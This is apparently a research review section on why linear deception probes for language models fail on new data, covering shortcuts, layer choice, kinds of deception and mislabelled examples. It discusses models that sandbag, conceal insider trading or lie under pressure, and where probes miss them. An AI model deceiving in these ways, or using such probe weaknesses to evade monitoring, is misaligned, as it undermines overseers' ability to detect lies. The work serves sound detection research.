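A shifted threshold is the easiest cause to identify because it leaves AUROC unchanged. A change in the scale of the activations is harder to spot. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests for it with probes that standardise each coordinate first. It scores these probes on new kinds of lies twice, once with the means and standard deviations from training and once with those of the new data. A change in the means adds the same amount to every score, so it affects only the threshold. A change in the standard deviations gives some coordinates more weight than others, which can also change the ranking. If using the new data's statistics raises the AUROC, part of the problem is scale, and unlabelled data from the new environment may be enough to correct that part.

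To test whether the best layer changed, the evaluator finds the layer where the ceiling probe does best and refits the probe there, using the original method and only the original training data. Applying the old weights to the new layer would not be a fair test because the same coordinate can mean different things at different layers.

To test for a shortcut, the evaluator first needs a candidate feature that the probe might be relying on. Coefficient retention, dataset identification and the probe's mistakes can each suggest one. In the complaint example, only 10% of non-complaints in training are informal, but informal messages make up 88% of the non-complaints that the shortcut probe flags. They make up 10% of the non-complaints flagged by the direction that ignores style. The evaluator can then balance the training data by style and refit the probe, which raises the transferred AUROC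 from 0.19 to 0.92.

### Deception probes outside their training data

Deception probes are a good worked example because researchers have proposed nearly all of these causes for their failures. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research fitted a logistic regression probe to Llama-3.3-70B's activations on simple true statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The researchers then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and concealing insider trading. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the AUROCs on these two were above 0.96.

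The probe scored ordinary chat responses much lower than responses from the deception scenarios. Apollo Research suggests that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself, and it did flag honest confessions of earlier lies. A threshold set on unrelated chat could therefore cause many false alarms on honest responses in conversations where deception is a topic.

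Smaller models have given worse results. An informal online post by one author reports AUROCs of 0.88–0.91 within datasets for five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, but an average of 0.468 over 30 transfers between datasets. The small models processed responses written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so the test is not a direct replication.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, using three datasets. The first has factual questions that the model must answer honestly or falsely, and the second has characters who deceive. The third comes from MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model.

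| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on roleplay | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The scores on the diagonal, where each probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, are perfect. Deception is therefore readable in both datasets, and nearly the whole gap comes from the probe's direction. An unrelated direction would score about 0.5, so the score of 0.15 suggests a reversal. Some feature, perhaps a shortcut, seems to predict deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

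### Four hypotheses and a change of layer

Kumar fixed predictions for four hypotheses before collecting the data.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is one direction | A probe from any dataset reaches 0.90 on the others, and extra dimensions don't help | All 24 transfers fell below 0.90 |
| It is a subspace of several dimensions | Several principal components stand out from chance, and using more of them helps | Five components reached 0.91–0.99, against 0.61–0.80 for one, but none stood out from chance |
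| It is a cone, in which the opposite of a deception direction is not one | The activations are asymmetric | Untestable without components that stand out |
| Probes detect entropy, the model's uncertainty about its output | Probe scores correlate with entropy above 0.8, and removing entropy lowers AUROC by more than 0.10 | The correlation was at most 0.45 and the largest drop was 0.004 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, so the test with one component measures how well the direction of greatest variance detects deception. That direction may be far worse than the best single direction. An ordinary linear probe also uses one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the factual questions at every model size, so one direction is enough within that dataset. The evidence against a universal direction comes from the transfer results.

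Kumar tested whether the best layer had moved by refitting the probes on the original data at the best layer for the target dataset. The average transferred AUROC fell by 0.05 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.03 for the 27-billion one, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the failures between datasets. However, the size of the change is uncertain, because the averages before refitting (0.71 and 0.60) don't match those calculated from the published transfer scores for the same condition (0.58 and 0.42).

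The layer mattered much more when the style changed. Kumar asked the models to respond in eight styles, such as pirate, childlike and sarcastic. At 27 billion parameters, the accuracy of the probe trained on plain responses fell to chance. Kumar then trained new probes on plain responses and four of the styles, and tested them on the other four.

| Probe for the largest model | Mean AUROC on the four held-out styles |
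|---|---|
| Plain training data, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain and styled training data, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Changing the layer accounts for 0.44 of the 0.50 improvement, and adding styles for only 0.06. Both layers scored about 1.00 on plain responses, so a validation set without styled responses could not have shown which layer would transfer better. Kumar concludes that the fragility was an artefact of narrow training data, but in this case the narrow data seem to have caused it mostly by leading to a poor choice of layer.

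### Searching for a direction that transfers

If a probe fails because of a shortcut, its training data may still contain a direction that works in other contexts. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on 231 roleplay responses and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, the model acts as a trader and may hide its use of inside information. In the third, it is told to sandbag.

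One study projected the training activations onto their first 100 principal components and searched for a subset that transfers. Starting with no components, the search repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target data. The study always fitted the probe's weights on the roleplay data and computed the final score on target examples left out of the search. For comparison, GPT-5-mini read the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference might transfer to other kinds of deception. A probe using the 19 components that received the top rating needed no target data.

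| AUROC | Insider trading, written report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay probe, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Roleplay probe, components rated by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Roleplay probe, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Ceiling probe | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third dataset was easier, with a transferred score of 0.874 and a ceiling of 0.950. The ordinary roleplay probe's most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the full activations. One component that the search selected for two targets contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. That contrast could plausibly apply to many kinds of deception.

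This is evidence that a more transferable direction exists in the roleplay data, but the search used target labels and had 100 components to choose from, so it could have kept those whose roleplay weights happened to have the right sign for the target. An evaluator could check for this by shuffling the roleplay labels and repeating the search. If the score were still around 0.9, the roleplay labels would have contributed little. The judge's selection avoids this problem. It closed 78% of the gap to the search's score for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

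### Do different kinds of deception need different probes?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe can cover all deception because there are different kinds of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, each followed by the same factual statement. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. The comparison covered only three layers, so it doesn't rule out a large layer effect like the one in Kumar's style test.

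They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The original general instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe with the best validation score raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The last figure is optimistic because the probe was chosen using the test scores. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The kind of deception does seem to affect which probe works best. On generated data where the kind was known, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the general probe in 12.

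But ceiling probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the average gap between the general probe and the ceiling is roughly 0.30. Even the optimistic matching recovers only about a third of that gap. The rest could be due to shortcuts in the training instructions or shortcuts in the test datasets that inflate the ceilings.

### Setting the explanations against each other

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
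|---|---|---|
| The probes used shortcuts | Varying the shortcut in training helps, and scores can reverse | Styled training data helped; one transfer scored 0.15 |
| Kinds of deception differ | A probe for the right kind does better, and training on other kinds helps little | Matching raised the mean by up to 0.108 |
| The best layer moved | Refitting at a better layer restores the score | True for styles, apparently not for datasets |
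| The labels mix different things | Examples with the same label differ in what the model did | Many "deceptive" answers in Kumar's data were correct |

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies instead of fitting probes. Training on half the kinds of lies raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other kinds reached only 0.70–0.75. Adding more kinds to the training data didn't help. This fits the view that kinds of deception differ, but detectors also transferred better between lies that were superficially similar. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to make text pictures worked on deliberate underperformance in chess, which also involves claiming inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on roleplay.

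*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a position between these, in which truth directions range from general to domain-specific. It also proposes that training a language model to be an assistant moves sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) further from other kinds of untruth. On this view, transfer should worsen gradually as the kinds of untruth become less alike. Earlier work gradually altered true and false statements but used a separate probe for each alteration, so it can't test this prediction.

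An evaluator can separate shortcuts from real differences between kinds by varying format and kind independently. Roleplay datasets often contain free-form dialogue and sandbagging datasets multiple-choice answers, so format and kind change together. Collecting both kinds in both formats lets the evaluator change one at a time. A probe that fails only when the format changes has used a shortcut. If it fails when the kind changes within one format, the kinds probably differ, at least in how the model represents them.

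### Accurate probes that miss their concept

A high ceiling shows that a probe can predict the label, but not that its direction represents the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this with 148 visual concepts in an image-recognition network. For "horse", for example, they fitted an ordinary probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly flagged as containing a horse. They then fitted a second probe using those 50 images as positives. Averaged over all concepts, the second type of probe was 74% accurate at detecting the real concept, although its training data contained no example of it. Ordinary probes reached 81%, and the cosine similarity between the two probes for each concept averaged 0.62.

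Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. They may well be right, but part of the similarity between the two probes is built into the procedure, because the second probe's positives are images that score high on the first. In the complaint example, the direction (1, 0) ignores style but still flags some non-complaints because of noise. The difference of means between these false positives and the other non-complaints is again in the direction (1, 0), so the second probe detects complaints well even though neither probe uses a shortcut. Examining what the false positives have in common is therefore more informative than measuring the second probe's accuracy.

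They also propose measuring alignment with the concept directly, for example by checking whether the parts of an image that raise the score overlap with the object. For text, an evaluator could check whether a probe's highest-scoring tokens are in the sentence that states the complaint or in the greeting.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make a more general objection in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They prove that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough set of random features. In a simulation, a linear probe could read a point's two coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 features of a network with random weights. A ceiling probe on a model with thousands of activation coordinates could therefore succeed even if the model had learned nothing specific about the concept. Running the same probe on a randomly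 initialised copy of the model is a useful control.

They suggest three further tests. The first reverses the probe and predicts the activations f from the property z:

R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

where W and μ are the fitted weights and intercept. This is the share of the activations' variance that the property explains. In the simulation it was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained to represent the coordinates, although forward probes were nearly perfect on both. The second test asks whether the property explains the main directions of variance, and the third whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another.

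These tests are stricter than most monitors need. A single concept such as complaint explains little of the variation in a language model's activations, so a probe with a low reverse score can still be useful. A shortcut can also raise the reverse score. In the complaint example, the label explains 51% of the variance when style matches it 90% of the time, but only 14% when style and label are unrelated. The transfer test is the most relevant of the three here, although Kutluozen and colleagues found that large enough random networks also did well on it.

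### Which examples belong in the same class?

Some deception datasets give the same label to a model that was told to lie, a model playing a dishonest character and a model that misleads on its own. A dataset labelled only by whether the answer is false would also count honest mistakes as deception. A probe trained on such data can score well by tracking any property that the positive examples share.

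| Response | States something false | Contradicts the model's answer to a neutral question | Follows an instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies when told to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers correctly despite being told to lie | No | No | Yes |
| Lies under pressure without being told to | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speaks as a deceptive character | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Makes an honest mistake | Yes | No | No |

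If a dataset contains only instructed lies and honest answers, all three properties match the label perfectly, and nobody can tell from the score which one the probe uses. Kumar's factual questions happened to include examples from another row of the table. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The largest model's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers, so the probe evidently responds to the instruction, or to an intention the instruction creates, rather than to the falsehood.

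An honest mistake should not count as a lie, because the model believes what it says. Honest mistakes are therefore good hard negatives for a lie detector. Whether instructed lies and roleplay belong in the same category is less clear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a model playing a deceptive character is engaged in strategic deception. It also distinguishes strategic deception from reflexive responses to a cue. For example, a stick insect causes false beliefs without having a strategy.

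Even when a model contradicts itself, it may not be lying. Hopkins and colleagues asked a question neutrally, repeated it under pressure and treated a changed answer as a possible lie. They then used GPT-5 to review the labels, which changed about 25% of them. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random variation between answers. They also point out that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role, in which case a contradiction would not be a lie.

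The ceiling probe helps to distinguish random label errors from a change in definition. If a share ε of the examples in each class belongs in the other class, and the errors are random, even a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of only

1 − ε

so a ceiling of 0.95 leaves room for at most about 5% of such errors. A consistent difference in definition need not lower the ceiling at all. If every roleplay response counts as a lie in one dataset and as honest in another, a ceiling probe can learn either rule perfectly, but a probe trained on one will fail on the other.

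To test whether the labels in the two environments follow different definitions, the evaluator can draw 200 examples from each, mix them and ask the same raters to relabel them by one written definition. If the transferred probe's AUROC on the target examples is 0.70 with the old labels and 0.82 with the new ones, then 0.12 of the apparent loss came from the labels. The raters should also record the kind of each example, such as instructed lie, roleplay or mistake, so that the evaluator can report a separate score for each kind. Someone who wants to monitor for unprompted lies can then ignore a high score on instructed ones.
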